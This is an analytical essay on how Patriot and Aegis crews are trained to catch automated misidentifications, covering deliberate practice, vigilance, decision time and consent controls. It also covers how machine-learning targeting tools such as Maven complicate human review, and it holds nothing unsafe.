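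4. The trainers choose a measure and a standard. The measure is whether anyone asks what the neighbour's own radar shows, and the standard is that someone asks before the crew fires.
5. If nobody asks, the instructor works out why.
6. In the after-action review, the instructor and crew discuss what happened and why the report was worthless as confirmation. The crew then practises the same skill again.

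The whole cycle depends on the job analysis. In 2003, the Defense Science Board complained that the Army rarely did this analysis properly and that most systems suffered the consequences throughout their service lives. For an automated weapon, analysts also need to know how the machine fails. Hawley and colleagues want developers to push a system until it gives wrong answers, find out why, and tell the crews. Without this information, scenario writers have to guess how the system fails. Even with it, they may lack equipment that can simulate the failures. The battalion in Kuwait, for example, had a trainer that could not reproduce the false tracks.

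Instructors can easily skimp on the diagnosis in step 5. A crew that didn't know batteries share labels needs a lesson on the network. If the officer assumed the assistant had asked, the crew needs to agree whose job it is to ask. If they meant to ask but another missile distracted them, they need practice with several tracks at once. An instructor who only replays the battle and tells them they shot down a friendly jet will probably just teach them to be more cautious, which could make them reject real threats.

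Step 6 is difficult because people learn best if they can immediately retry what they got wrong, but they soon memorise a scenario they repeat. The instructor can prevent memorisation by changing the scenario so that it still requires the same skill. For example, the unreliable confirmation in the next exercise might come from an aircraft's radio report.

### Deliberate practice, and why the basics come first

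Crews need someone to correct them as well as more scenarios to run. *Generalizability of the Deliberate Practice Technique for Training Higher-Order Skills* (Beaubien, Alexander and colleagues, 2009) lists the main features of deliberate practice. Learners repeat a skill many times in short exercises that stop and start, working on problems hard enough that they are likely to be unprepared for them. An active coach with few students gives them feedback aimed at their weaknesses.

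In the simulated battles of the pre-deployment exercises described earlier, a crew might fight for 45 minutes and make one real decision. In the same time, a coach could set ten three-minute problems and discuss each for a minute and a half.

Deliberate practice is supposed to make expert habits nearly automatic, so crews need to practise the right habits to avoid the unthinking behaviour that the Army's board of inquiry criticised. It is good if an operator automatically reads a track's speed and asks where a report came from, but the decision to fire or hold fire should depend on what they find.

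Hawley and Mares's plan builds routine expertise first. New crews begin with ordinary air battles in which the tracks are what they seem. This order makes sense because operators can't spot an odd track until they know what normal ones look like, and they have little attention to spare while they are still looking for the right control. Crews then develop adaptive expertise by practicing on increasingly unfamiliar problems.

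The later practice may never happen, because a battalion that is short of certified crews has a good reason to stop after the basics. Klein and his colleague Linda Pierce also warned that the Army's "crawl, walk, run" method can prevent crews from becoming adaptive if instructors use it to protect them from mistakes. One solution would be to include an occasional wrong label even in the basic course, so that recruits never get used to a computer that is always right.

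Klein and Pierce thought most crews could become adaptive but most would not. Hawley and colleagues blame this mainly on the many hours of practice required, and also on shortages of expert coaches, equipment and good scenarios. Changes in crew membership are another obstacle, because the research they cite suggests that teams develop this skill best by practising together. Coordination training may help. Hawley and Mares cite a 1995 Army aviation study in which teaching aircrews to coordinate worked about as well as keeping the same crews together.

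### A hard case, minute by minute

In an invented scenario, a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode is protecting an airfield. The enemy has anti-radiation missiles, and two friendly jets are due back later. Track 31 appears 90 kilometres away at a height of 9,000 metres, flying towards the battery at 310 metres per second. If it is a missile, the crew must fire within three and a half minutes to be sure of stopping it.

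| Time | New information | Drilled crew | Expert crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The computer labels the track an anti-radiation missile and recommends firing | Sends an electronic challenge | Sends a challenge and reads the speed, which is low for such a missile but possible |
| 0:20 | No reply | Takes this as confirmation | Remembers that the computer already used the missing reply to choose the label |
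| 0:40 | A neighbouring battery reports the same missile | Fires | Asks what the neighbour's own radar shows, and decides to make a final decision by 3:20 |
| 1:10 | The neighbour has only read the label on the network | | Ignores the report and looks for an aircraft that could have launched a missile, but finds none |
| 1:45 | Battalion headquarters says the friendly jets are not due for 12 minutes, but one has stopped answering its radio | | Considers whether a damaged jet might be returning early |
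| 2:30 | The track slows to 270 metres per second and turns towards the airfield, which has its own radar | | Realises that a missile might also turn towards that radar, and calls the airfield |
| 3:00 | Air traffic controllers see an unidentified aircraft lining up with the runway | | Holds fire and warns the neighbouring battery |

The drilled crew took care to look for evidence besides the computer's label, and the missing reply and the neighbour's report seemed to provide it. But the computer had already used the missing reply in assigning the label, and the neighbour's report was only a copy of the label, so the crew had counted the same evidence three times.

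The expert crew kept asking what it would expect to see if the track were a friendly jet. A copied label didn't help, because it would look the same for a jet or a missile. The absence of a launching aircraft and the approach to the runway both fitted a jet better than a missile. The crew also worked out how long it could safely wait, which matters because an operator who waits without a deadline may just be failing to decide.

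To score the exercise, an instructor could freeze it at 0:40 and ask each crew to rank its first three choices from a list of five. The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer marks such rankings by comparing them with those of experts. Any option that someone leaves out counts as rank 4. The program squares the difference between the two ranks for each option and adds up the results, so a score of zero means perfect agreement. In this example, the hasty crew makes two of the experts' checks but would then fire:

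| Option | Experts' rank | Drilled crew | Hasty crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the track's speed and past path | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ask what the neighbour's own radar shows | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ask headquarters about returning jets | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fire | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeat the challenge | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total score | 0 | 26 | 4 |

The drilled crew gets the worst possible score. The hasty crew scores 15% of the worst possible and earns the trainer's top rating, "similar" to the experts, which covers anything below 20%. Yet the hasty crew plans to fire without asking about the returning jets. A score based on agreement with experts can miss a fatal choice, so instructors should separately record whether the crew shot down a friendly aircraft.

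They also need a companion scenario in which the track is a real missile, to show whether a crew can tell the two cases apart or has only learned to hold fire. It could begin the same way, but the neighbour's own radar would confirm the track, an enemy aircraft would have been in the right place to launch the missile, and the missile would keep coming straight at the battery.

### What soldiers think they have learned

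The trainer consists of five computer modules about an invented war in the southeastern United States. Users study still pictures of a radar screen, make decisions and pick the facts that influenced them. The first module gives feedback after every decision. In the last three, users whose choices differ too much from the experts' end up in a catastrophe and can then reconsider.

Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg tried it for an average of two hours and 13 minutes. Most were enlisted assistants, and none were lieutenants, who often run the engagements. There was no comparison group.

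Afterwards, the soldiers rated their skills before and after the training on a scale from 0 to 7. They reported statistically significant gains in six of 11 areas, mostly in setting priorities and anticipating the enemy's actions. The average rating for setting work priorities rose from 3.9 to 4.9. The average for dealing with wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, which narrowly missed significance.

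This is weak evidence that the soldiers improved. They gave both sets of ratings after the training, and people who have just spent two hours on a course may remember themselves as worse than they were. The researchers also made 11 comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. Under the strictest common correction, none of the six gains would be statistically significant.

The soldiers liked the training, and 18 of the 20 called the scenarios realistic. That matters to a commander who has to persuade tired crews to use it, but liking a course is a poor guide to what people have learned from it.

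### Performance in exercises

The scores within the trainer don't show improvement either, because the modules became harder. The average fell from 76% in the first module to 64% in the second, then to 53% and 42%. The researchers report a slight recovery to 48% in the last module, but this looks like a mistake, because the percentage assumes 15 items and the module's three problems had 19. With 19, the average would be about 39%.

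A low score does not always mean poor judgement, either. The "right" answers were the consensus of a small panel of experts, and some soldiers disagreed with them. Two became visibly frustrated after giving low priority to a swarm of attack drones that the experts considered much more urgent. The researchers suggest that instructors use such disagreements to start a discussion.

In the first problem, an anomalous track was labelled as a ballistic missile, and soldiers could choose more than one response. Fourteen put the track on hold and 14 reported the anomaly, while only one set it for automatic engagement. The training had hardly begun, so it can't have caused this. The soldiers evidently had some ability to question a label when they had plenty of time and knew that the exercise was about judgement. Their main difficulty on duty might be noticing, in the middle of a battle, that a track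 deserves a closer look, and a series of still pictures gives them little practice at that.

Hawley's own laboratory and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course for Patriot crews that was closer to what he recommends. It used stand-alone simulators, prototype lessons and expert soldiers as coaches. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the results were positive, both for how well the training worked and how soldiers received it. But he gave no scores or number of participants, and did not mention a comparison group, so readers can't tell how large the benefit was.

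Units were then able to acquire the extra simulators. Hawley's team considered deliberate practice the most important part, but there was little follow-up on it, apparently because buying equipment was easier than changing how instructors taught.

Outside air defence, Beaubien and colleagues tested software that taught leadership in urban operations through deliberate practice. Ninety-seven soldiers watched short videos of tactical problems, wrote down what they would do, and then marked which of the experts' actions they had included. Their average score rose from 40% in the first module to 68% in the fourth, then levelled off, ending at 67% in the sixth.

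Each module presented a new problem, so the soldiers' judgement may really have improved. But they marked their own work, and may have learned what sort of answer the experts preferred. Everyone also did the modules in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier. The study had no comparison group, and none of the participants came from the airborne infantry, for whom the software was intended. The researchers worked for the company that made the software.

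An earlier Army programme called Think Like a Commander used much the same approach. Captains studied a brief tactical problem, listed everything they thought mattered, and compared their lists with an expert's. They practised a fixed set of thinking habits, such as considering what an intelligent enemy would do. As they worked through more problems, captains identified more of the experts' considerations, even though they had less time for each problem. This suggests that people can practise habits of thought much like drills. But a captain who lists the right considerations may still make a poor decision.

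The Navy's research after the Vincennes disaster dealt more directly with ambiguous tracks. Hawley and Mares summarise its main lessons: good decisions depend on understanding the situation, marginally skilled operators can't reach that understanding however good their displays are, and training should develop adaptability and teamwork. These conclusions support Hawley's argument, but they are recommendations, not measurements of how much any course helped.

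One of the Navy's projects tested a course in which the psychologist Marvin Cohen and his colleagues taught officers to treat their view of a track as a story about what its crew intended. The officers looked for evidence that conflicted with the story and asked what they would have to assume to explain it away. In one exercise, an instructor told them to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown their assessment to be wrong, and to explain how that could be. In experiments with naval officers, the training led them to notice more conflicting evidence and come up with more alternative explanations.

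The drilled crew in the invented scenario badly needed these skills, but finding more explanations is useful only if people can choose between them. A clever officer can nearly always think of a reason a missile might be a friendly jet, so a trial should also count how often trained officers hold fire against real threats.

### Results in combat

The best-known combat evidence for realistic training comes from the US Navy's Fighter Weapons School, usually called Top Gun. Between 1965 and 1968, Navy pilots over Vietnam shot down two to four enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat, depending on the count. The Navy opened Top Gun in 1969. Its instructors played the enemy, flew aircraft that handled differently from the students' own, and reviewed each fight in detail. When large-scale air combat resumed in 1972, the Navy's ratio rose to about 12 to one. The US Air Force had no similar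 programme until after the war, and its ratio stayed at around two to one.

The Navy's Top Gun program is a natural experiment, with the Air Force as the comparison group, and the difference between the two was large. Top Gun had most of the features of deliberate practice, and its instructors could surprise students in ways a fixed script would not allow.

But the two services also flew different missions, often against different opponents and with different missiles, and the Navy had worked to make its missiles more reliable. The Navy's later ratio also comes from only roughly two dozen victories and two losses, so two more losses would have halved it. The training probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the change it caused.

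The lesson may not carry over to Patriot crews. A fighter pilot learns within minutes who won a practice dogfight, and can train against a thinking opponent on any clear day. The ratio also measures success against enemies, not how well pilots recognised friendly aircraft.

### Surprises nobody has trained for

Practice with varied cases plausibly helps people with new cases of a similar kind. Hawley also wants crews to cope with failures that trainers have not foreseen, but none of these studies shows that practice on hard cases prepares crews for such failures. The team that tested the Patriot trainer says it could not tell whether soldiers made better decisions back on the job, let alone in a new kind of situation.

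The closest test is the experiment with a simulated spacecraft, where students who had experienced missed alarms became better at catching them but no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. Those students had practised only briefly and with only one type of failure. People who practise with many types might learn a more general skill.

Recent trials don't show how well practice on hard cases works. The 2025 study of doctors with AI training compared correct and faulty advice, not different kinds of training, and the 2026 study of traffic-light cues tested a warning display.

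Knowledge of how the system works may carry over best to situations operators have not practised. Drzymala and colleagues asked Patriot soldiers which single skill would most improve their supervision of the system. Of 31 answers, eight concerned knowledge of the system and seven critical or adaptive thinking. An operator who knows that the computer uses a missing reply to choose its label can recognise double-counted evidence in many unfamiliar situations. If such knowledge does carry over best, instructors should use hard cases to explain how the system reaches its results, as well as to exercise judgement.

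The Army could test this by keeping one kind of failure out of training. Half the crews would practise on other hard cases while the rest spent the same hours on conventional exercises, and then both groups would face the failure that neither had seen. If 30% of conventionally trained crews and 60% of the others would catch it, the Army would need about 40 crews in each group, with one such case per crew, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Army had about 40 Patriot batteries across the region during the 2003 war, so at two certified crews per battery, the test would have needed practically every crew. Fewer crews would be enough if each faced several unfamiliar failures, mixed with real threats so that the evaluators could also count how often crews wrongly held fire.

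## What training cannot fix, and what redesign can

Even a crew that has mastered every hard case in the simulator has to be alert when a real one appears and have enough time to think. General Vane raised both problems in 2004 when he asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew stays ready through a day of boredom for "one minute of panic".

Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect people who monitor an automated system to stay highly vigilant for long, and he calls reliable supervision of a complex one "an unreasonable performance expectation". He also doubts that "adequately trained" has a clear meaning for such work, which creates a problem for his own argument. If an automated weapon is safe only when experts operate it, someone has to be able to say what an expert can do, and parts of the job may be too hard for anyone.

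### Attention on a long watch

*An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* traces research on the problem to radar operators in the Second World War, whose performance got worse the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial and reported when it occasionally moved two steps instead of one.

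Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review Mackworth's experiments and the research that followed. Mackworth's volunteers missed more targets after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or prevent the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In later work the decline sometimes began within five minutes. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count the decline among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. They also report that performance declines less when people are motivated and interested, so the limit is not completely fixed.

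Psychologists disagree about why people miss more targets over time. People might become worse at telling targets from other events, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate think several causes operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task.

The right remedy depends on the cause. An operator who has stopped looking needs a break or an alarm, but one who has become reluctant to report targets may have adapted to how rarely they appear. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this explanation, in which people start by expecting too many targets, then cut back their reports until these roughly match the number of real ones. A Patriot operator who sees the computer make one mistake a year could likewise learn almost never to object. More frequent practice cases might counteract that, although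 nobody should mix simulated missiles into the display of a live weapon.

Conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a control station. The volunteers usually looked for faint or brief signals that came many times an hour, whereas Patriot's computer finds the tracks and the crew has to notice that a clearly displayed label is wrong. Crew members can also talk to each other. The research is a good reason to doubt that anyone stays alert through a 12-hour shift, but a commander can't use it to predict how many wrong labels a crew will miss in the eleventh hour.

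The most promising remedies change the work schedule. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A battery with enough qualified people could rotate its operators between the console and other tasks.

After regaining attention, an operator who has not been watching closely still has to work out which aircraft are in the air, what the system is set to do and what other units are seeing. Hawley says people whose tasks a machine has taken over are slower to notice something abnormal and to take back control. He interprets Vane's minute of panic as the crew scrambling to work these things out, but gives no figure for how long that takes. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* also lists slower responses among controllers' lapses when automation handles their routine tasks.

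### How many seconds a crew has

A crew that must approve a shot can decide at any time from the track's first appearance until the last moment when firing would still work. When the system fires automatically, the crew must stop a wrong shot before launch or in the few seconds afterward when it can still abort the missile.

A crew can have very little time to respond to a missile. In 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS that the ballistic missiles the Houthis fired at ships travelled at about 3,000 miles an hour. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer Mason, said he could see one coming one to two minutes away and then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do (Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* has both interviews). In those 9 to 15 seconds, a missile at that speed travels about 7.5 to 12.5 miles.

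Suppose an expert Patriot officer needs these times, which are invented, to check a suspicious track:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 3 |
| Work out what else is happening | 15 |
| Check the track's speed and path | 5 |
| Ask another unit what its radar shows | 20 |
| Decide and act | 4 |
| Total | 47 |

The officer can do everything on the list in a minute, which is how long the British inquiry thought the crew had before they shot down the Tornado. Noticing, checking the speed and acting take 12 seconds, so an officer with 15 seconds can do that much only if they already know what else is happening. Nine seconds is too short even for that. Training might make the officer quicker, but halving the time for every step on the list would still leave a total of 23.5 seconds.

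In the shortest engagements, an expert judges a track no better than a well-drilled novice, because both have time only to carry out a decision someone has already made. Smith credited his crew's "ready proficiency", which is the right quality to want from them in those seconds.

Expertise can still help before an attack, when people decide which mode to use, where to point the launchers and which friendly aircraft may fly nearby. They can also check whether the identification equipment works, which the Gettysburg's crew needed to know. These tasks take judgement, and a crew can practise them without time pressure.

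The crews who defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 had hours to prepare but little time to fight. In Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025), a transcript of a Pentagon briefing, General Dan Caine says that about 44 American soldiers stayed with two Patriot batteries after most people had left the base. The first warnings came in the morning, and Iran attacked at about 7:30 p.m. The crews knew beforehand that they would have roughly two minutes "to either succeed or fail". Caine called it the largest Patriot engagement in American history.

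A few hours' warning can change the job a great deal. These crews knew which evening to be alert, which largely spared them the problem that worried Vane. Caine did not say which mode the crews used or whether any friendly aircraft were nearby, so the battle isn't evidence that they could have spotted a wrongly labelled jet.

### Giving control back with Weapon Safe

If people have too little control over an automatic system, engineers can give some back at a chosen point. The Army did this with Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents.

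Units improvised something similar in 2003 by keeping launchers on standby. Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal that Weapon Safe has the same effect without the drawbacks. With Weapon Safe, a tactical director can ready the launchers without causing an unintended launch like the one he describes at Karbala.

This is the kind of problem that redesign solves better than training. The Army could have taught every director to remember what "ready" did in each mode, but some would still have forgotten under pressure.

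But requiring consent prevents only the launches that nobody intended. Kahn and colleagues point out that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot at a misidentified track. At Karbala, the operators believed a missile was heading for Echo Battery, so they might well have given their consent if Weapon Safe had required it.

Consent also takes time. Suppose 20 real missiles arrive within two minutes, and a crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot. Even if the crew makes no mistakes, it can approve only 12 shots. It fires at none of the other eight missiles, and people may die because of the time the crew took to check each shot.

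As a compromise, the system could ask the crew for consent only when a track looks odd, for instance because it is slow for a missile or only one radar detects it. If two of the 20 tracks met that description, the crew would have about a minute for each while the system dealt with the rest. But engineers have to write the rule for what counts as odd, and it will miss oddities they did not expect. The rule might have caught White's jet if the track showed the jet's own speed, but not if the track was a convincing phantom.

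Such a prompt would also have to stand out. According to *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, people do better on long monitoring tasks when signals are more conspicuous or a warning comes first. But adding alerts is not always enough. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to give them more prominent warnings to keep drivers attentive. Drivers could ignore some of the new safety features, and four months later the American road safety regulator began investigating the update. A warning tied to one doubtful track is more useful than a general reminder to pay attention, which did not help Mackworth's volunteers either.

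### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show how much an organisation's choices matter when the technology is similar. These are the matching functions:

| What the machine does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | Separate rules for sending challenges, assigning identities and removing false tracks |
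| Picks out threats, and people fire | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless someone stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

Aegis and Patriot crews can also identify tracks by hand, but Aegis's automatic rules are more adjustable. Its crew can switch them on one at a time or together, and can limit automatic challenges to a particular area. A crew might let the computer clear storm clutter from the screen while people identify every aircraft. Patriot crews have less choice because their automatic mode is nearly all-or-none.

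The Army and Navy also used their systems differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, citing the short time available against ballistic missiles as one reason. The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the identification equipment might be faulty.

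The Navy's approach looks safer, but the comparison doesn't prove it. A warship's crew fights from a room full of people, while a Patriot control station has three. Kahn and colleagues don't report how often either kind of crew caught the machine's mistakes, and they conclude that neither approach is fail-safe. The crew of the Vincennes misjudged an airliner that Aegis was tracking correctly. In 2024 the Gettysburg's crew trusted faulty identification equipment, 33 years after a warning about it appeared in the manual.

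A sceptical rule can still lead to a wrong shot. The same manual instructs sailors that if an aircraft has not given the right reply and time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule would have treated the Tornado as an enemy.

After 2003, the Army modelled a new fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters on the combat information centre of the Navy's Aegis cruisers. According to Hawley's 2007 review, the new centre might take over the decision to fire. Air defenders had come to think that two people in a van could no longer run engagements. More people with more information should judge better, but Hawley wanted proof that they could do it in time. For example, if a missile allowed 15 seconds, a centre that needed 40 would decide too late.

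### The case for less human checking

It may be better to leave people out of the final decision if they cannot stay alert, have no time to judge and may do more harm than good by overriding an accurate machine. Donald Norman called partial automation a "dangerous middle ground", where the machine is too unreliable to leave alone and people are too detached to help. Designers can avoid it by returning to manual control or by automating more, but manual control cannot stop a volley of ballistic missiles.

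Hawley accepts this for saturation attacks, in which more missiles arrive than people can handle individually.

Outside such attacks the case is weaker. It depends on how accurate the machine is in the conditions where it will be used, and Patriot's automatic mode came from a system built for much emptier skies. A software fault can also affect every battery that runs the program, so they will tend to make the same mistake about the same track, whereas independent crews might make different ones.

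Fuller automation doesn't remove the need for training, either. Hawley's team was mildly surprised that its design changes, meant to strengthen the operators' control, kept creating new training needs. Each change to the equipment changed how crews should use it, so they had more to learn. Weapon Safe is simple, but somebody has to know when to switch it on and, during an attack by 20 missiles, when to switch it off. If engineers removed the final human check, the people who choose the settings beforehand would need to understand the system even better, because nobody could correct their mistakes later.

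### Limiting the automatic mode

A commander can also keep the design as it is and restrict when crews may use it. The obvious rule, allowing automatic fire against ballistic missiles but not against aircraft, relies on the computer to classify targets correctly. At Karbala it classified White's jet, or a phantom near it, as a ballistic missile.

A better restriction would use conditions that people can confirm without the computer's label. Commanders could allow automatic fire only after air traffic controllers have cleared friendly aircraft from an area, or only during an attack that several kinds of sensor have detected. If no friendly aircraft are in the area, a wrong label may waste an interceptor but will not kill a friendly pilot. However, keeping the area clear is difficult when the air force is flying thousands of sorties through it.

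Restrictions can also go too far. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, which in Hawley's view took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the order hurt nobody, but it would look reckless if a missile had hit a barracks while a crew waited for permission.

### Testing with crews before the design is fixed

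Many of these problems would be cheaper to solve before a system enters service. Hawley says there are few firm rules for dividing work between people and automation, and that specialists like him are better at spotting problems in a prototype than on paper. Designers therefore have to test prototypes with expert operators working in real time. Cooley and McKneely (2012), in *Command and Control Systems Engineering*, similarly propose combining rapid prototyping with cognitive engineering, which designs equipment around how its users think.

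The Pentagon usually does most of its testing late, when changes cost the most. A more extreme example is the American air traffic control system that the government abandoned in the 1990s after spending more than $3.5 billion. According to Hawley's 2007 review, controllers were reluctant to accept it, and tests suggested that it might not be reliable enough. A crude early version might have revealed both problems for a small fraction of that sum.

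Testers can also run a test and learn nothing from it, which Congress's audit office calls a "hollow test". Hawley saw signs of one in the Patriot trial of 2006 and 2007, where the crews had not learned the new software properly and planners rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses. When a badly prepared crew fails, nobody can tell whether the crew or the design is at fault. Asking the crew doesn't settle it, because people new to a system don't know what they are missing.

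Early tests therefore need well-trained crews, which is difficult when nobody has used the system before. Experienced operators of the older equipment are probably the best substitute. The tests should also include long, dull watches. A crew just starting a 45-minute simulated battle is at its most alert, so its results are weak evidence of how it would react to one strange track after nine quiet hours.

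Hawley's review reports that when tests revealed problems, officials often dismissed them as isolated training issues that the Army could fix later, and mostly it never did. Programme managers had to produce a plan for fixing faulty equipment, but no one had to produce one for faulty training. This gives engineers and officials an incentive to describe a design fault as a training problem. Hawley's call for expert crews can unintentionally help them do this, because they can always say that a better operator would have coped.

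### Choosing between training, redesign and restriction

A practical way to choose between training and redesign is to put the best available crew in the situation where an ordinary crew failed, with the same screen and the same amount of time. The crew should be rested and expecting trouble, but not know what kind.

If the expert crew copes, the situation is within human ability and training is a reasonable remedy. Crews can probably be trained, for example, to recognise when a neighbour's report merely repeats the computer's label. The trainers should then repeat the test late in a long shift. If the experts fail then, more instruction is unlikely to help, and the unit needs shorter watches, more people or a better alert.

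If the experts fail even when they are fresh, designers should find out what they lacked. They may have needed a link to the aircraft that was tracking the jet correctly, a display that showed the jet's speed beside its label, or a launcher control that did only one thing. Redesign is also the better choice when experts succeed only by remembering a trap in the design, because an ordinary crew will eventually forget it.

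Even with the best displays, people will not have enough time in some situations. Commanders must then either let the machine act alone or not use it. Automatic fire is the better choice when the attack is certain, missing it would kill many people and friendly aircraft are elsewhere. Where friendly aircraft are numerous and the threat is small, commanders should keep the automatic mode off and accept that a missile may occasionally get through.

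The hardest case is a mass missile attack in airspace full of friendly aircraft, because people can die if the crew waits and a missile gets through, or if it fires and hits a friendly aircraft. Commanders can make this situation rarer by keeping aircraft away from defended areas when they expect an attack. Redesign takes years, so a force already at war may have to rely on such restrictions and its existing crews until the redesigned system is ready.

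## Weapons and targeting tools that use machine learning

Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot and Aegis use to classify a track. Newer military software often relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. Engineers would give the program thousands of correctly labeled recorded tracks, and it would adjust a very large number of internal settings until its own labels mostly matched. The program might be more accurate than a rule about speed, height and angle of descent, but nobody could read the rule it follows.

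The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting. It picks out possible targets from drone video, satellite images and other intelligence, and military staff decide what to do about them. Maven doesn't fire anything, so its users are not weapon operators like a Patriot crew, but like the crew they have to decide when to accept the system's output.

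*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that most research on trust in machines dealt with older kinds of automation, and much less with AI. The later experiments with radiologists, tutors and cadets filled part of that gap and found the same tendency to accept wrong advice, so Hawley's basic worry applies to AI too. But the trainer's job changes, because a machine-learning program's failures are harder to list, an update can change where they occur, and a targeting tool can produce more recommendations than its users can check.

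### Failures that nobody can list

When a system follows written rules, trainers can look for hard cases near the limits of those rules, such as a jet that barely meets the criteria for a missile. A machine-learning system has no written limits to guide that search. It tends to do well on cases that resemble its training examples and badly on others, and its confidence can be just as high when it is wrong.

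According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Maven's image-recognition software had been trained on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use when Americans tried to follow refugees with it at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and its developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy dropped to 30% in snowfall. These figures are too old to show how good Maven is now. But a user who knew only the overall figure of 60% would have trusted the tool far too much in snow.

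An enemy can also cause failures on purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research in which a few pieces of tape made an image-recognition system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An army could try something similar with paint on its vehicles, and a trick it invents during a war won't be in any exercise written beforehand.

The contrast with older systems is easy to exaggerate. Engineers could in principle trace every step of Patriot's logic, but Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks in Kuwait. Engineers can run a learned program on a hundred thousand labelled images and count its errors in each kind of weather. Trainers may therefore know more about how often it fails than they did with older systems, though less about why.

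This affects how trainers should build a library of hard cases. They can start from known faults in the logic for Patriot, but for a learned program they need to start from conditions, such as snow, dust, unfamiliar terrain, old images and camouflage, and look for errors in each. Picking cases at random is a poor method because it can miss rare conditions. If the program fails badly in a condition that accounts for one image in 200, a random library of 200 images has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The program should be right in many of the cases from each condition, as in Patriot exercises.

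Hawley's premise that checking takes deep knowledge also has to change for these tools. He wants operators to understand how the software reaches its results, but nobody can teach that if the engineers don't know. An analyst can still learn how well the program has performed in different conditions, and can know a great deal about the targets, such as tanks. Expertise in the subject probably matters more here than expertise in the software.

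### Updates after certification

Patriot crews already had to relearn tasks when the Army changed the software. Crews can find it harder to adjust when a machine-learning model is retrained, because its pattern of errors may change while the screen, buttons and manual stay the same.

Here is an invented example. A team uses a tool that is poor at recognising vehicles in snow. The team has learned to check every recommendation from a snowy area and to accept the rest, and it catches every error that it checks for. The developers then add snowy images to the training data. The new version does much better in snow but starts to mistake some farm machinery for armoured vehicles. For 1,000 recommendations in each setting, the errors are:

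| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in snow | 300 | 50 |
| Errors on summer farmland | 20 | 80 |
| All errors | 320 | 130 |
| Errors that get past the team | 20 | 80 |

The new version makes less than half as many mistakes as the old one, but the team misses four times as many, because their judgement was well calibrated to the old version.

American policy partly addresses this. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms "substantially differ" enough to take it outside the original approval. But this clause doesn't address whether the crew's certification is still valid. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks, as Patriot and Aegis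 often do, are exempt from senior review, though they must still go through ordinary testing and approval.

A unit could tie operators' certification to changes in the software's behaviour. Before installing an update, engineers would run the old and new versions on the same test cases and group the cases where they disagreed by condition. If there were few such cases, operators would need only a short notice. If there were many, operators would study them and then take a test on new ones. Anyone who failed would stop approving the software's recommendations until they passed, much as Israeli Patriot operators came off alert duty when they failed a periodic exam.

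The timing of refresher training would then depend on how often the program is updated as well as on how fast skills fade. A team that practises every eleven weeks could still be out of date if the developers retrain the program every month. Practising on last year's errors could do harm by strengthening habits that no longer suit the current version. A commander could avoid the problem by pausing updates during a deployment, but the unit would then be using a program with faults that the developers had already fixed.

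### More targets than people can check

If *n* reviewers each have *m* minutes a day to check targets and the tool recommends *T* targets a day, they can spend an average of *n* × *m* / *T* minutes on each.

Just Security reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. This was ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets over 40 days, or an average of 425 a day. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 analysts each have ten hours a day for checking:

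| Targets per day | Minutes of review per target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 120 |
| 425 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 12 |

If two analysts have to check each target independently, these times halve. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets a day would require 50 analysts.

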